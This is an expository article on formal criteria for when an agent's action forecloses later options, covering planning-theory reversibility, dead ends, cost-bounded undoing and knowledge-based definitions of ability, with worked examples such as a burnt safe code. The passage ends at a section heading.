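# Formal criteria for plans that preserve an agent's future options

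## What it means for an action to close off a later choice

An action forecloses an option when the option was available to an agent before the action but not after it. For example, felling an old tree forecloses sitting in its shade next summer, but pruning it does not. An agent is anything whose choices between actions affect what happens next, such as a person, a robot or a computer program.

Researchers in several fields have tried to turn this everyday idea into a formal test. Planning theorists, who study how a machine can compute a course of action, ask when a robot cannot undo a step. Logicians who work on knowledge and action ask how much an agent must know to count as able to do something. Economists have studied the value of keeping alternatives open when people are unsure what they will want later, and information theorists have measured how much influence an agent keeps over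 its surroundings. The resulting tests give different results even for two-step plans, but they share a vocabulary that comes mostly from planning theory.

### States, plans and strategies

A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, as some model represents it. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) defined a situation as the state of the whole universe at an instant, but added that nobody will ever write one out in full. Working models are far smaller. Nau, in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, describes a yard with one robot, two containers and three loading docks. A state of this yard specifies where the robot is, what it is carrying, and where each container is. The model leaves out everything else, including the weight of the containers and the condition of the road.

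A transition model consists of the states, the actions possible in each, and the state or states to which each action can lead. Nau writes $\gamma(s,a)$ for the state that results from taking action $a$ in state $s$. If the action is impossible in that state, $\gamma(s,a)$ is undefined, as when a robot at dock 3 tries to pick up a container at dock 1. Some models also allow an action to have several possible results. In *Deliberation with Nondeterministic Domain Models*, Nau gives unintended outcomes, outside events and uncertainty as the reasons for this.

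A plan is a sequence of actions, such as "drive to dock 1, pick up the container, drive back to dock 3". The agent can carry it out if each action is possible in the state that the previous one produces. Plans may also branch on what the agent observes. In an example from McCarthy and Hayes, a man walks seventeen blocks south, turns right, and keeps walking until the street sign reads Chestnut Street. He does not need to know beforehand how many blocks that last part will take. *Planning for Contingencies* describes a planning program, Cassandra, that builds branching plans by postponing decisions. Each postponed decision becomes a step of the plan, with the information it requires as a precondition.

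A strategy, or policy, is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent may meet. For cargo arriving at a harbour, the rule might be to unload an item if it is on the ship, park it if it is on the quay, and deliver it if it is parked. A strategy always has a next action, whereas a plan can run out or lack a branch for a situation that arises. Strategies are therefore the natural choice for analysing what an agent could still bring about from some point on.

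### Knowledge as situations the agent cannot tell apart

Agents rarely know which state they are in. The standard way to model this goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who in 1962 analysed knowledge in terms of the situations that an agent's information does not rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives an example. Zoe cannot see into her yard, which may contain a hen that clucks all the time, and may contain a dog that never barks. There are four possible situations: hen and dog, hen alone, dog alone, and neither. Zoe hears clucking, so she can rule out the last two, but she cannot tell the first from the second. She therefore knows that there is a hen, because both remaining situations include one, but not whether there is a dog.

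In general, an agent knows something in a situation exactly when it is true in every situation compatible with the agent's information there. Ignorance is then a matter of how many situations remain, and learning is a matter of striking some out. The actual situation is always among those that remain, so on this definition nobody can know anything false. (People believe false things all the time, of course, including things about themselves. The definition covers knowledge only.)

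An agent can also act to learn. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) distinguishes sensing actions, which change what the agent knows but not the external world, from ordinary actions, which change the world. If Zoe looks over the fence, the yard stays the same, but she now considers only one situation possible instead of two.

### The common form, and what it leaves blank

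Write $A(o,s)$ for "option $o$ is available in state $s$". Every criterion then has the same form. Action $a$, taken in state $s$, forecloses option $o$ when

$$A(o,s)\ \text{ holds and }\ A(o,\gamma(s,a))\ \text{ does not.}$$

For a whole plan, the second state is the one the agent reaches at the end. If an action can lead to several states, the definition must also specify whether losing the option in just one of them counts as closing it off.

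The form does not yet determine which actions close off a later choice, because $A$ is still unspecified. Under some choices of options, every action forecloses something. For example, the option of standing at dock 1 at exactly nine o'clock is gone a minute later, even if the robot does nothing. If the only option is to be in some state or other, no action forecloses anything, because that option survives every action. Three things have to be fixed before the form can distinguish one plan from another.

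Whether an action closes off an option depends partly on what counts as an option. An option might be a particular state, a goal that many states satisfy (such as the container being at dock 1, regardless of route or time), or a set of outcomes that the agent cannot choose among. *Technical Framework*, which sets out a formal model of agents acting at the same time, treats actions as "package deals" to account for this last case. In its example, an agent can do $a$, which leads to $t_1$ or $t_2$ depending on what somebody else does, or $b$, which leads to $t_3$ or $t_4$. The agent can choose between the two pairs but not between the outcomes within a pair. Whether it had "the option of $t_1$" depends on whether an option must be something the agent can secure or can be something that might result from its action.

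McCarthy and Hayes laid the groundwork for defining "available". They modeled the world as a system of connected machines, with the agent as one of them. To find out what the agent can do, we cut the lines that carry its output and supply the signals ourselves. The agent can bring about a condition if some sequence of signals would do so, whether or not the agent will actually send it. The answer depends on where we cut. If we cut at a man's joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would take him over. If we cut at the nerves that lead to his muscles, he can't jump over the building, but he can ride a unicycle, even if he has never learned how. If we cut further in, at the point where he decides, he can't dial the President's secret telephone number, because he doesn't know it, though he could dial the same digits if someone read them out to him.

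The last sense of "can" in this series is one in which a person can do only what he actually does. McCarthy and Hayes dismissed it as superfluous, and it would be useless as a test of lost options, since an agent would never have more than one. They gave a similar list of senses for computer programs. In the loosest, a program can achieve a goal if some subprogram would achieve it, whether or not the program has any information about that subprogram. In a stricter sense, the program must also be able to check a proof, based on information in its memory, that the subprogram works. In the third, the program's ordinary problem-solving procedure would find the subprogram if it tried to achieve the goal.

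They concluded that one should not look for a single best notion of "can", because people use all of them. That seems right for ordinary speech, but a test for foreclosure has to specify which notion it uses, because it applies that notion both before and after the action, and an option can disappear in one sense while it survives in another.

Whether an action closes off a later choice also depends on the baseline, the situation with which its result is compared. Usually this is the situation before the action. Suppose a rowing boat lies loose on a beach, and the noon tide will carry it off unless someone ties it up. At eleven its owner shoves it out to sea. Before the shove she could have tied it up and gone rowing tomorrow, and now she cannot, so by this baseline she has foreclosed the trip. If the baseline is instead what would have happened had she done nothing, the shove has foreclosed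 nothing, because the tide would have taken the boat anyway. McCarthy and Hayes defined causes in this second way, saying that a part of the system caused a condition if a change in that part's output would have prevented it. Neither baseline is plainly right. The first makes agents responsible for losses that were coming regardless, and under the second, an owner who watches the tide take her boat has foreclosed nothing.

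Whether an action closes off a later choice depends on the model used to describe the situation. McCarthy and Hayes conceded that the result of an action nobody takes is defined only in some representation of the world, not in the world itself, though they thought there was good reason to prefer the usual division of the world into people and things. Nau notes that, in practice, the model is unlikely to represent the agent's surroundings perfectly. A test for lost options can detect only those that the model can represent.

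### The burnt note

One example can show how the criteria differ. It starts from a safe described by Robert Moore, a computer scientist who wrote one of the first full treatments of how knowledge and action depend on each other. In *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action* (1980), Moore observed that the planning programs of the time treated an agent as able to achieve whatever some physically possible action would achieve. Anyone with working hands is physically able to dial the combination of a given safe, but Moore pointed out that it would be misleading to conclude that anyone can open it. Someone who has the combination on a piece of paper, however, can open the safe by reading the combination and then dialling it. McCarthy and Hayes had used a combination safe for much the same purpose in 1969, and Moore credits them with being the first in artificial intelligence to notice the problem.

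Now suppose the agent has a reason to burn the note that holds the safe's code. The code has three digits, so there are a thousand candidates, and the safe locks permanently after one wrong try. The room is cold tonight, and the note is the only fuel in it. Burning the note tonight is worth 2 to the agent, but by morning the cold will have passed and the note will be worth nothing as fuel. Tomorrow the agent learns whether it needs the contents of the safe. With probability 0.3 it does, and the contents are worth 10. Otherwise they are worth nothing. The agent can read the note without losing any value. Let $m$ be the probability that the agent, having read the code tonight, still remembers it when it learns whether it needs the contents.

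The agent has three plans to choose from.

| Plan for tonight | Payoff tonight | The note tomorrow | Codes the agent cannot rule out when the news comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn the note unread | 2 | ash | 1,000 |
| Read the note, then burn it | 2 | ash | 1 with probability $m$, otherwise 1,000 |
| Leave the note alone | 0 | intact | 1,000, or 1 as soon as it reads the note |

Leaving the note alone has an expected payoff of $0.3 \times 10 = 3$. Burning it unread has an expected payoff of 2, plus 0.003 for the chance of a lucky guess. Reading and then burning it has an expected payoff between about 2 and 5, depending on $m$. These figures let us compare the plans' expected payoffs, but the puzzle is which plan forecloses the option of opening the safe tomorrow.

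The morning after either fire, the room contains the same ash and the same safe with the same dial, and some sequence of three digits would still open the safe. Nothing outside the agent's head shows whether it read the note before burning it. A criterion that leaves the agent's knowledge out of the state must therefore treat the two fires alike, while one that includes it may distinguish them. Reading the note and then burning it is hard to classify because the plan destroys one means of access to the safe, the paper, but may preserve another, the agent's memory of the digits.

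Formal criteria differ in what they count as closing off a later choice. Planning theorists usually check whether the agent can undo its action and return to its earlier state. Logicians of knowledge and action, following Moore, count an option as available when the agent knows how to reach it. A related approach is to fix the agent's strategy first and see which outcomes remain possible while the agent follows it. Economists treat tomorrow's choice as a menu, worth keeping long because the agent doesn't yet know what it will want, so what the agent learns about its options matters more to them than its means of reaching them. Information theorists measure, in bits, how much the agent's actions can still change what it later observes. Researchers who want artificial agents to avoid side effects compare the best scores an agent could reach, on a range of goals, with the scores it could have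 reached otherwise. People using different criteria could therefore agree on everything an action did and still disagree about whether it closed off a later choice.

Some difficulties remain after choosing a criterion. A sound test may take too long to compute for any plan of realistic size. It is also not obvious that an option the agent keeps should count if the agent would never take it. Finally, the agent has to estimate $m$ tonight, about its own memory tomorrow, and may get it wrong.

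## Options as the ability to undo what was done

Planning theorists call an action reversible if some sequence of further actions would return the agent to its previous state. Driving from one dock to another is reversible if there is a road back, but felling a tree is not.

An agent that can undo an action keeps every option it had before acting. Here an option is a goal, and it is available in a state if some sequence of actions leads from that state to the goal. An agent that can return to the state it left can go on from there to any goal it could have reached before, though the route may be longer.

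This argument holds whatever the agent's goals are. An agent can check whether it can undo a step without knowing what it will want later or what the rest of its plan is. This helps robots that plan only a few moves ahead. *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, 2021) points out that such robots can take reversible actions safely without a separate list of safe states. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues) mentions a use in cloud computing, where such a check can warn users that a change to the system will be permanent.

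### Invertible actions and dead ends

A dead end is a state from which the agent can no longer reach its goal. *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* (Hoffmann, 2005) includes a planning problem in which rovers collect soil and rock samples and send the data to a lander. Each sample is available only once. If a rover that cannot reach the lander picks one up, the goal becomes permanently unreachable, even if the rover can still drive around.

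The simplest guarantee against dead ends is that every action has a one-step inverse. Koehler and Hoffmann (2000), in *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings*, describe a state as a set of facts and an action $a$ by three lists: the facts it requires, $pre(a)$, the facts it makes true, $add(a)$, and the facts it makes false, $del(a)$. Driving from dock 3 to dock 1 requires the fact "robot at dock 3", adds "robot at dock 1" and deletes "robot at dock 3". An action $\bar a$ is an inverse of $a$ when

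$$pre(\bar a)\subseteq (pre(a)\cup add(a))\setminus del(a),\qquad add(\bar a)=del(a),\qquad del(\bar a)=add(a).$$

In words, $a$ leaves in place everything $\bar a$ requires, and $\bar a$ restores what $a$ deleted and deletes what $a$ added. Driving from dock 1 to dock 3 meets all three conditions.

For $\bar a$ to lead back to exactly the same state, $a$ must also delete only facts that it requires and add only facts that were false. Suppose a robot can press "on" whether or not the lamp is already lit. If the lamp was lit, pressing "on" and then "off" leaves it unlit, so the original state is not restored. Hoffmann calls an action invertible if it has an inverse and meets these two conditions.

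Koehler and Hoffmann prove that invertible actions rule out dead ends if the agent can reach its goal from the initial state. After taking actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$, the agent can return to the initial state by applying their inverses in reverse order, $\bar a_n,\dots,\bar a_1$, and then follow any plan that works from there. Therefore, no state it can reach is a dead end. The proof needs the assumption about the initial state because an agent that starts in a dead end can take reversible actions forever without getting out.

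### From one state, from every state, and by one plan

One-step inverses are more than this argument needs. Chrpa and colleagues consider a truck that drives from A to B along a one-way road. It cannot turn round, but if other one-way roads run from B to C and from C to A, it can get back in two moves. An action $a$ is reversible from a state $s$ if there is some sequence of actions $\pi$, of any length, such that

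$$\gamma(\gamma(s,a),\pi)=s.$$

An action is universally reversible if, for every state $s$ in which it is possible, some sequence of actions $\pi$ leads back to $s$ after the action is taken. The sequence may differ from state to state. If the same $\pi$ works for a whole set of states, the action is uniformly reversible over that set, and $\pi$ is its reverse plan. The action is universally uniformly reversible if the same $\pi$ works for every state in which the action is possible.

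The truck's detour through C works wherever the packages are, so the same plan reverses the drive in every state. But if a truck may enter only an empty location, the detour fails whenever something else occupies C, and the drive is uniformly reversible only over the states in which C is free.

A single reverse plan is useful because the agent does not need to remember where it started. *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*, by Med, Chrpa and colleagues, gives the example of a coin toss. If the coin showed heads, the agent can undo a toss by tossing again until heads comes up, and likewise for tails. The toss is therefore reversible from both states, but no single reverse plan covers both. When to stop depends on which side was up before, and the coin no longer shows that, so an agent that has forgotten cannot undo the toss.

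Med and colleagues prove that if an action changes some feature of the world without first requiring it to have a particular value, no single strategy can guarantee a return to every possible starting state. For example, suppose an agent can paint a door green whatever its current colour. A red door and a blue door both end up green, and nobody can tell from the green door alone which colour to restore.

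### Actions with several possible outcomes

When actions can have several outcomes, an attempt to undo an action may fail, so Med and colleagues distinguish weak from strong reversal. A strategy weakly reverses $a$ from $s$ if, after each outcome of $a$, at least one possible run of the strategy ends in $s$. It strongly reverses $a$ if the strategy stops only in $s$ and the agent can still get back to $s$ from every state it passes through on the way.

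Strong reversal assumes what planners call fairness, which means that if an agent repeats an action endlessly, each possible outcome of that action keeps occurring. Under this assumption, an agent that keeps retrying a step will eventually succeed.

In one example, an agent airs a room by opening the window, which leaves the door open too. Closing the window may break it, and no action can repair it. The airing is weakly reversible because the agent might close the window without breaking it, but success isn't guaranteed. In a variant, the window cannot break if the door is shut. Shutting the door sometimes fails, but the agent can keep trying until it works and then close the window safely. This makes the airing strongly reversible if both were closed at the start.

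Weak reversal is a poor test for lost options because it counts an action as reversible even when undoing it depends on chance. Med and colleagues describe a bowling alley in which one action sets all the pins upright and another rolls a ball, which may knock down any combination of them. Rolling a ball could recreate whatever arrangement stood there before the reset, so it weakly reverses the reset from every state. Yet the old arrangement is no longer available in any useful sense, since the roll may produce a different one. An agent that wants to be sure of keeping its options needs strong reversal.

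### How much it costs to go back

Strong reversal guarantees that the agent eventually gets back, but it doesn't limit the cost of returning. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) adds this limit by giving every action a positive cost and setting a budget $k$ for the return. An action is weakly reversible within $k$ if, after each of its outcomes, at least one successful way back costs at most $k$. It is strongly reversible within $k$ if some strategy guarantees the return and costs at most $k$ even in the worst case.

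Their example is a software agent that shops online for a user. It can search for an item, add the item to the cart, remove it, place the order, cancel an order that has not shipped, or return one that has. Returning an item costs 10 and every other action costs 1. Adding an item fails if the product sells out first, and the agent then has to search again.

Adding an item to the cart is strongly reversible within a budget of 1. If the action succeeds, the agent can remove the item. If the product has sold out, the agent can search for it again. Either step has a cost of exactly 1 and returns the agent to where it was, with a candidate item and an empty cart.

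To undo placing the order, the agent must get back to having the item in the cart. If the order has not shipped, it can cancel, search and add the item again, for a total cost of 3. If the order has shipped, it must return the item, search and add it again, which costs $10+1+1=12$. Even weak reversal therefore needs a budget of at least 12. Each time the product sells out before it reaches the cart, another search and another attempt add 2 to the cost, so the total after shipping may be 14, 16 or any higher even number. Under fairness the agent will eventually succeed, but its worst-case cost has no finite limit. Canonaco and colleagues prove that, in general, a guaranteed way back has a finite worst-case cost exactly when it contains no loop.

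They propose using such budgets to decide when an agent should act alone. A tool-using agent could take an action by itself if the cost of undoing that action is guaranteed to be small, and ask a human otherwise. The shopping agent would fill the cart freely but get approval before placing the order.

However, the worst case is a coarse measure. Suppose each attempt to add the item succeeds with probability $p$. The expected cost of undoing a shipped order is then $10+2/p$, which is about 12.2 if $p$ is 0.9 and 2,010 if $p$ is 0.001. The worst-case cost is unbounded in both cases, so the test treats them alike. Canonaco and colleagues leave out expected costs because the planning models they use list an action's possible outcomes without probabilities.

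They tried the approach on 1,871 actions from 20 standard planning problems with uncertain outcomes. For each action, they looked for a single strategy that would reverse it from every state. Deciding reversibility can be as hard as planning, so they searched only among steps that involve the features in the action's own requirements. The results below use a cost of 1 for every action.

| What Canonaco and colleagues found for the action | Number of actions |
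|---|---|
| A guaranteed way back with a finite worst-case cost | 383 |
| A guaranteed way back, but with a loop, so no finite worst-case cost | 506 |
| A possible way back, but no guaranteed one | 11 |
| No way back from some outcome, wherever the agent takes the action | 158 |
| No conclusion | 813 |

About a fifth of the actions (383) thus have a guaranteed way back within a bounded number of steps, with a median of 1 and a maximum of 2. For the 900 actions with at least a possible way back, the best case takes a median of 5 steps and a maximum of 9. The 383 exclude every action whose way back contains a loop, so their low figures don't show that guaranteed ways back are short in general.

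One air-travel problem accounts for 504 of the 506 actions with loops. Med and colleagues earlier classified the same 504 as strongly reversible. That classification still holds, but the way back that Canonaco and colleagues found for each has no limit on the number of steps. Without that problem, 383 of the remaining 396 actions with a possible way back also have one that is guaranteed and bounded. How often a way back is guaranteed but unbounded therefore depends almost entirely on which problems are in the collection.

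The 813 actions for which the search reached no conclusion may still be reversible, and a wider search might also find lower-cost ways to undo the others, or ways without loops. When Canonaco and colleagues assigned higher costs to actions that involve more features of the situation, the average best-case cost rose from 4.5 to more than 17, but every action stayed in its class.

### Irreversible acts that cost nothing

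The plainest objection to the planners' test is that many irreversible actions do no harm. Koehler and Hoffmann discuss a planning problem about changing tyres, in which the agent can inflate a flat tyre but has no action for letting the air out. By the test, inflating the tyre forecloses something. But the goal does not call for a flat tyre, and neither does any other action, so adding a "deflate" action would be pointless. (The same problem includes an action called "cuss", which, the two note, one could remove without changing anything.)

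Returning to exactly the same state is also a strict requirement. Hoffmann describes a traveller whose every move records the destination as visited. After moving to a new town, the traveller can go back but cannot make that town unvisited again, so every such move is irreversible even though the traveller can still go everywhere.

Hoffmann requires only that the agent avoid dead ends. A problem that is solvable at the start has none if each action meets one of two conditions. The first is that the agent can follow the action with another that restores everything it deleted and destroys nothing that was true before, as when the traveller goes home. The second is that the action's results are permanent and the facts it deletes matter neither to the goal nor to any other action, as with the tyre. To show that these conditions are enough, Hoffmann has the agent undo every action it can, then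 follow a plan that would have worked from the start, skipping the steps it has already carried out permanently.

In practice, the two demands often give different results. Of 30 common planning problems that Hoffmann examined, 10 let the agent reverse every step with a single action. In another 10, some step had no such inverse, yet no dead end could arise. The remaining 10 contained dead ends. A rule against steps without a direct inverse would have ruled out moves in the middle group for no benefit, although in some of those cases the agent could presumably have got back by a longer route. These proportions are weak evidence about problems outside planning research, since the collection comes largely from planning competitions. Koehler and Hoffmann remark that planning researchers favoured invertible problems in their benchmarks, perhaps unconsciously, and they cite manufacturing and a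 robot crossing a road as problems that are not invertible.

A defender of the stricter test can reply that "harmless" here means harmless for one given goal. If the driver later wants to fit the wheel into a small boot, the flat tyre is useful. An agent must know its future goal to look for dead ends, whereas reversibility was originally attractive because it didn't require that knowledge. An agent that is unsure of its future goals could list several and avoid dead ends for each, but this would protect it only for the goals on the list. The stricter test doesn't require the agent to name any goals, and whether that justifies the strictness depends on how little the agent can foresee.

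### Undoing an action too late

The test can also be too lenient, because an option may expire while the agent is on its way back. In the rowing boat example, the boat lies untied on the beach until the noon tide. At eleven its owner walks to the village, half an hour away. The walk is fully reversible, but even if she turns round at once, she gets back at noon, and the boat floats off before she can tie it up.

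If the model of the situation includes a clock, every action is irreversible, including the walk and sitting on the beach, because no action brings back eleven o'clock. If the model has no clock, the walk counts as reversible, but the test doesn't account for the deadline. Outside events raise the same problem. Morak and colleagues connect reversibility with research on planning against "acts of nature", events that may occur whatever the agent does. A transition model can represent the tide as a possible outcome of each of the owner's actions. Strong reversal then fails, as it should, but only if the modeler has included the tide.

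A better reply is to use a budget, leaving the clock out of the state and setting the cost of each action to the time it takes. When the owner reaches the village, 30 minutes remain. Tying up the boat takes 5, so she has a budget of 25 minutes for the way back, which takes 30. The walk therefore fails the test, but a walk of ten minutes each way would pass. Canonaco and colleagues do not discuss deadlines, but they introduce budgets for a closely related reason, which is that recovery may require a long, expensive or disruptive process.

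The difficulty with this repair is that nobody can set the budget without knowing which option is at stake and when it expires. Money raises the same problem. The shopping agent that returns an item is 10 poorer, yet it counts as back in its old state because the model treats money as a cost of acting and not as part of the state. If the state included the user's bank balance, no order would be reversible when returning it costs money. Someone has to decide which losses an agent can incur and still count as back in its old state, because the definition of reversibility does not settle this.

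### Both fires fail

In the safe example, only leaving the note alone passes the planners' test. Burning the note is irreversible whether or not the agent has read it, because no sequence of actions turns ash back into a note. For the same reason, burning it still fails under weak reversal or with a larger budget.

The test seems right to reject burning the note unread, but too harsh in also rejecting the plan of reading the note and then burning it. With the payoffs given earlier, that plan is worth more than leaving the note alone if the agent's chance $m$ of remembering the code exceeds about one third, and an agent with an excellent memory loses very little by it. Adding the agent's knowledge to the state makes the test even harsher, because the agent cannot forget the code at will, so merely reading the note becomes irreversible too.

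The weaker demand, that the agent avoid dead ends, is instead too permissive. Suppose the goal is to have the safe open tomorrow, and the states describe only the room. After either fire, the safe's dial still works, and dialing the three correct digits would open it. So neither fire leads to a dead end, and by this criterion even the agent that burned the note unread has kept its option. This is because a goal counts as reachable whenever some sequence of actions leads to it, even if the agent cannot tell which of a thousand sequences that is.

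## Options as goals the agent knows how to reach

Many planning programs count a goal as reachable even if the agent could reach it only by guessing. Moore traced this mistake to how the programs describe actions. "Dialling the combination" refers to one series of turns, but an agent that doesn't know the combination doesn't know which series that is. Moore proposed that an agent can achieve a goal by an action if it knows what the action is and knows that the action would achieve the goal.

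The same principle covers phoning someone, which requires knowing the number, and pushing a block to a named place, which requires knowing where the place is. It also shows why feasibility is not enough for ability. Suppose the combination is 11-22-33. Anyone who can work a dial can dial those numbers and open the safe, so if ability required only a feasible and effective action, they could all open it without knowing the combination. Moore made this objection to McCarthy and Hayes's treatment of the safe.

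The case for requiring knowledge is that an agent cannot plan around an outcome it would reach only by luck. In *A Logic of Knowing How*, Wang (2015) gives the example of someone who happens to buy the winning lottery ticket. The buyer was able to win but did not know how, because nothing they could do would guarantee it. *Doing without action types* (2020) distinguishes a causal sense of ability from an epistemic sense, which requires knowledge. If options are things an agent can decide to use, they require ability in the epistemic sense.

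The agent need not have all the information already. Moore (1985) points out in *A Formal Theory of Knowledge and Action* that an agent with incomplete knowledge has to check whether it knows enough to carry out its plan, and also has to work out how to get the information it lacks.

### A strategy the agent can follow

*Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus* (Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues, 2000) turned this idea into a definition that covers long plans with observations along the way. In its example, a treasure is behind one of two doors and a monster is behind the other. The plan "if the treasure is behind door 1, go through door 1, otherwise go through door 2" always leads to the treasure, but an agent that doesn't know where the treasure is cannot carry it out. If one of the doors has a window, the agent can look through it first and then follow the plan.

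A strategy $\sigma$ gives an action for every situation. A situation $s'$ is on the path of $\sigma$ from $s$, written $OnPath(\sigma,s,s')$, if $s'$ is $s$ itself or if the agent gets from $s$ to $s'$ by taking the action $\sigma$ gives at every step.

Next, the agent can get to a goal $\varphi$ by following $\sigma$ if the path contains a situation in which the agent knows that $\varphi$ holds, and if at every step before that the agent knows which action $\sigma$ prescribes:

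$$CanGet(\varphi,\sigma,s)\;:=\;\exists s'\big[OnPath(\sigma,s,s')\wedge Know(\varphi,s')\wedge\forall s^*\big(s\le s^*<s'\rightarrow\exists a\,Know(\sigma(now)=a,\,s^*)\big)\big].$$

Finally, the agent can achieve the goal if there is one strategy that it knows will get it there:

$$Can(\varphi,s)\;:=\;\exists\sigma\,Know(CanGet(\varphi,\sigma,now),\,s).$$

The word "now" stands for whichever situation the agent may be in, as far as it knows.

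Without a window, the agent at the doors considers two situations possible. The strategy "go through door 1" leads to the treasure in only one of them, so the agent does not know that it will succeed. The strategy "go through the door that hides the treasure" succeeds in both, but it prescribes door 1 in one situation and door 2 in the other, so the agent does not know what to do. No other strategy does better, so $Can$ does not hold. With a window, the strategy "look, then go through the door that hides the treasure" begins with the same action in both situations. After looking, the agent considers only one situation possible and knows which door to take.

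### Why a simpler definition fails on a tree

Lespérance and colleagues also describe an agent that wants to cut down a tree. The tree will fall after a finite number of strokes, but the agent doesn't know how many, or even an upper limit. If the agent can check whether the tree is down, it can fell the tree, because it knows that it can alternate between checking and chopping until the tree has fallen, however many strokes that takes. If it can't check, $Can$ fails, because the agent never comes to know that it has reached its goal.

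Defining ability one action at a time would be simpler. An agent would be able to achieve a goal if it already knows that the goal holds, or if there is an action after which it knows that it will be able to achieve the goal. To avoid circularity, we would start with the set of situations in which the agent knows that the goal holds, then repeatedly add those in which it knows that some action leads into the set, until there are none left to add.

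In the tree example, this process stops without adding anything. An agent that has just seen the tree standing has no single action that it knows will bring it into the starting set, because one more stroke may not fell the tree and another look may show it still standing. The simpler definition therefore wrongly implies that the agent cannot fell the tree.

The simpler definition fails here because it counts steps back from the goal. The agent knows that some number of strokes will be enough, but there is no particular number that it knows will be enough. If it knew that forty would always be enough, the simpler definition would give the right answer. Dropping the starting set doesn't help either, because the recursive condition alone is consistent with every goal being achievable all the time.

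### A way forward, but no freedom to wait

Although the recursive condition fails as a definition, it is true of $Can$. Lespérance and colleagues prove this as their Proposition 5:

$$Can(\varphi,s)\;\equiv\;Know(\varphi,s)\;\vee\;\exists a\,Know\big(Can(\varphi,\gamma(now,a)),\,s\big).$$

They assume, for simplicity, that every action is possible in every situation. They also assume that the agent knows what it knows and knows what it doesn't know. Logicians call the second of these properties negative introspection, and both directions of the proof depend on it.

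It follows that if an agent can achieve a goal but does not yet know that the goal holds, it has at least one action that it knows will keep the goal achievable.

The proposition does not imply that the agent can put off acting. Suppose the owner of the rowing boat needs five minutes to tie it up before the noon tide. At ten o'clock she can sit on the beach for a while and still go rowing tomorrow. At five to twelve she can still keep the boat only if she ties it up at once. The proposition holds at both times because she knows of an action that keeps her goal achievable, but that action need not be waiting.

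An agent that always chooses actions that keep its goal achievable may still never reach it. The woodcutter can look at the tree every day for a year without making a stroke, and felling it remains achievable. The guarantee also covers only one goal at a time. If the agent has two, the only action that keeps one achievable may make the other unachievable.

### Able before the action and unable after it

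Putting $Can$ in place of "available" in the general form gives a test for lost options. Action $a$ forecloses goal $\varphi$ in situation $s$ when

$$Can(\varphi,s)\wedge\neg Can(\varphi,\gamma(s,a)).$$

This test follows directly from Lespérance and colleagues' definition of ability, though they do not state it. They wanted an account of ability that others could use to specify planners.

This criterion is often more lenient than requiring reversibility. If the agent knows a copy of the code is in a drawer, burning the note unread removes no options, because the agent can look the code up. The same would be true if the safe allowed unlimited tries, because the agent would know that trying all thousand codes must eventually open it.

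The $Can$ test is stricter than a test of physical reversibility when an action destroys only information. Suppose an agent has two keys that look alike, one of which opens a door while the other jams the lock permanently. The agent shuffles them with its eyes shut. Some movement of its hands would put the keys back in their old places, so a test based only on the keys' positions would count the shuffle as reversible. But the agent no longer knows which key to use, so under the $Can$ test the shuffle has removed the option of opening the door.

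A serious objection is that the test doesn't count losses that result from ignorance. Suppose an agent burns a folded slip of paper without knowing that the safe's code is on it. The agent had no strategy that it knew would open the safe, so under the test it lost nothing. The less an agent learns about its surroundings, the fewer options it can foreclose by this standard. One can reply that the test is for agents checking their own plans, and that no agent can take account of an option it doesn't know it has. This is a fair defence of the test as a planning tool, but it doesn't help an outside observer who wants to know whether the agent did any damage.

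The test can also count options that the agent can't reach in practice, because $Know$ covers everything that follows from the agent's information. Suppose the safe's door bears a number several hundred digits long, and the code is the smaller of its two prime factors. Only one code is compatible with what the agent has read, so the agent counts as knowing it, even if it could never factor the number. By this test, burning a note with the factor on it would therefore not remove any options. Wang notes a similar problem in his own logic, where an agent knows how to reach a goal whenever its abilities include a plan that would work.

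Lespérance and colleagues partly address this by distinguishing agents that look ahead from agents that don't. Given the instruction "look through the window, then pick a door so that you end up at the treasure", an agent that looks ahead will pick the right door, while one that picks arbitrarily may meet the monster. They prove that $Can$ matches the ability of the agent that looks ahead. A less capable agent needs a narrower notion of ability, which would change the test's results.

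### Knowing that a strategy exists

An agent can know that some strategy will work without having a strategy that it knows will work. For a single action, these conditions differ in the order of two quantifiers. Here $v\sim s$ means that the agent cannot tell state $v$ from its actual state $s$, and $v\xrightarrow{a}u$ means that action $a$ can lead from $v$ to $u$. We assume that every action is possible.

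$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Some action works:}\quad &\exists a\;\forall u\,(s\xrightarrow{a}u\Rightarrow\varphi(u))\\
\text{The agent knows that some action works:}\quad &\forall v\sim s\;\exists a\;\forall u\,(v\xrightarrow{a}u\Rightarrow\varphi(u))\\
\text{There is an action the agent knows works:}\quad &\exists a\;\forall v\sim s\;\forall u\,(v\xrightarrow{a}u\Rightarrow\varphi(u))
\end{aligned}$$

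The last line implies the other two, but neither of them implies it. *2018 KR Tutorial 1* (2018) describes the first condition, for groups of agents, as having a strategy, and the last as knowing how. In the middle line, the action may vary with the state, and the agent doesn't know which state it is in. *Knowing How to Play* (Herzig and Troquard, 2006) illustrates this with a blind agent beside a lamp. The agent can switch the lamp on if it is off, or leave it alone if it is already on. The agent knows that one of these actions will leave the lamp lit, but not which one.

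Many logicians deal with this by allowing only uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action in all situations the agent cannot tell apart. In *Constructive Knowledge*, Jamroga and Ågotnes describe a robber in a bank vault who does not know the code to the safe. The rule "if the code is 00000, type 00000; if it is 00001, type 00001", and so on, would open the safe, but it is not uniform because the robber cannot tell these situations apart.

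Jamroga and Ågotnes show that uniformity alone is not enough for ability. Suppose the banker has set the code to 23087 and gone to lunch. The strategy "type 23087, whatever happens" is uniform, and it works. The robber even knows that some uniform strategy works, because one exists for every possible code, but he can't tell which strategy that is. He has the ability only if a single strategy succeeds from every situation he might be in, which $Can$ also requires.

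### Know-how as a single operator

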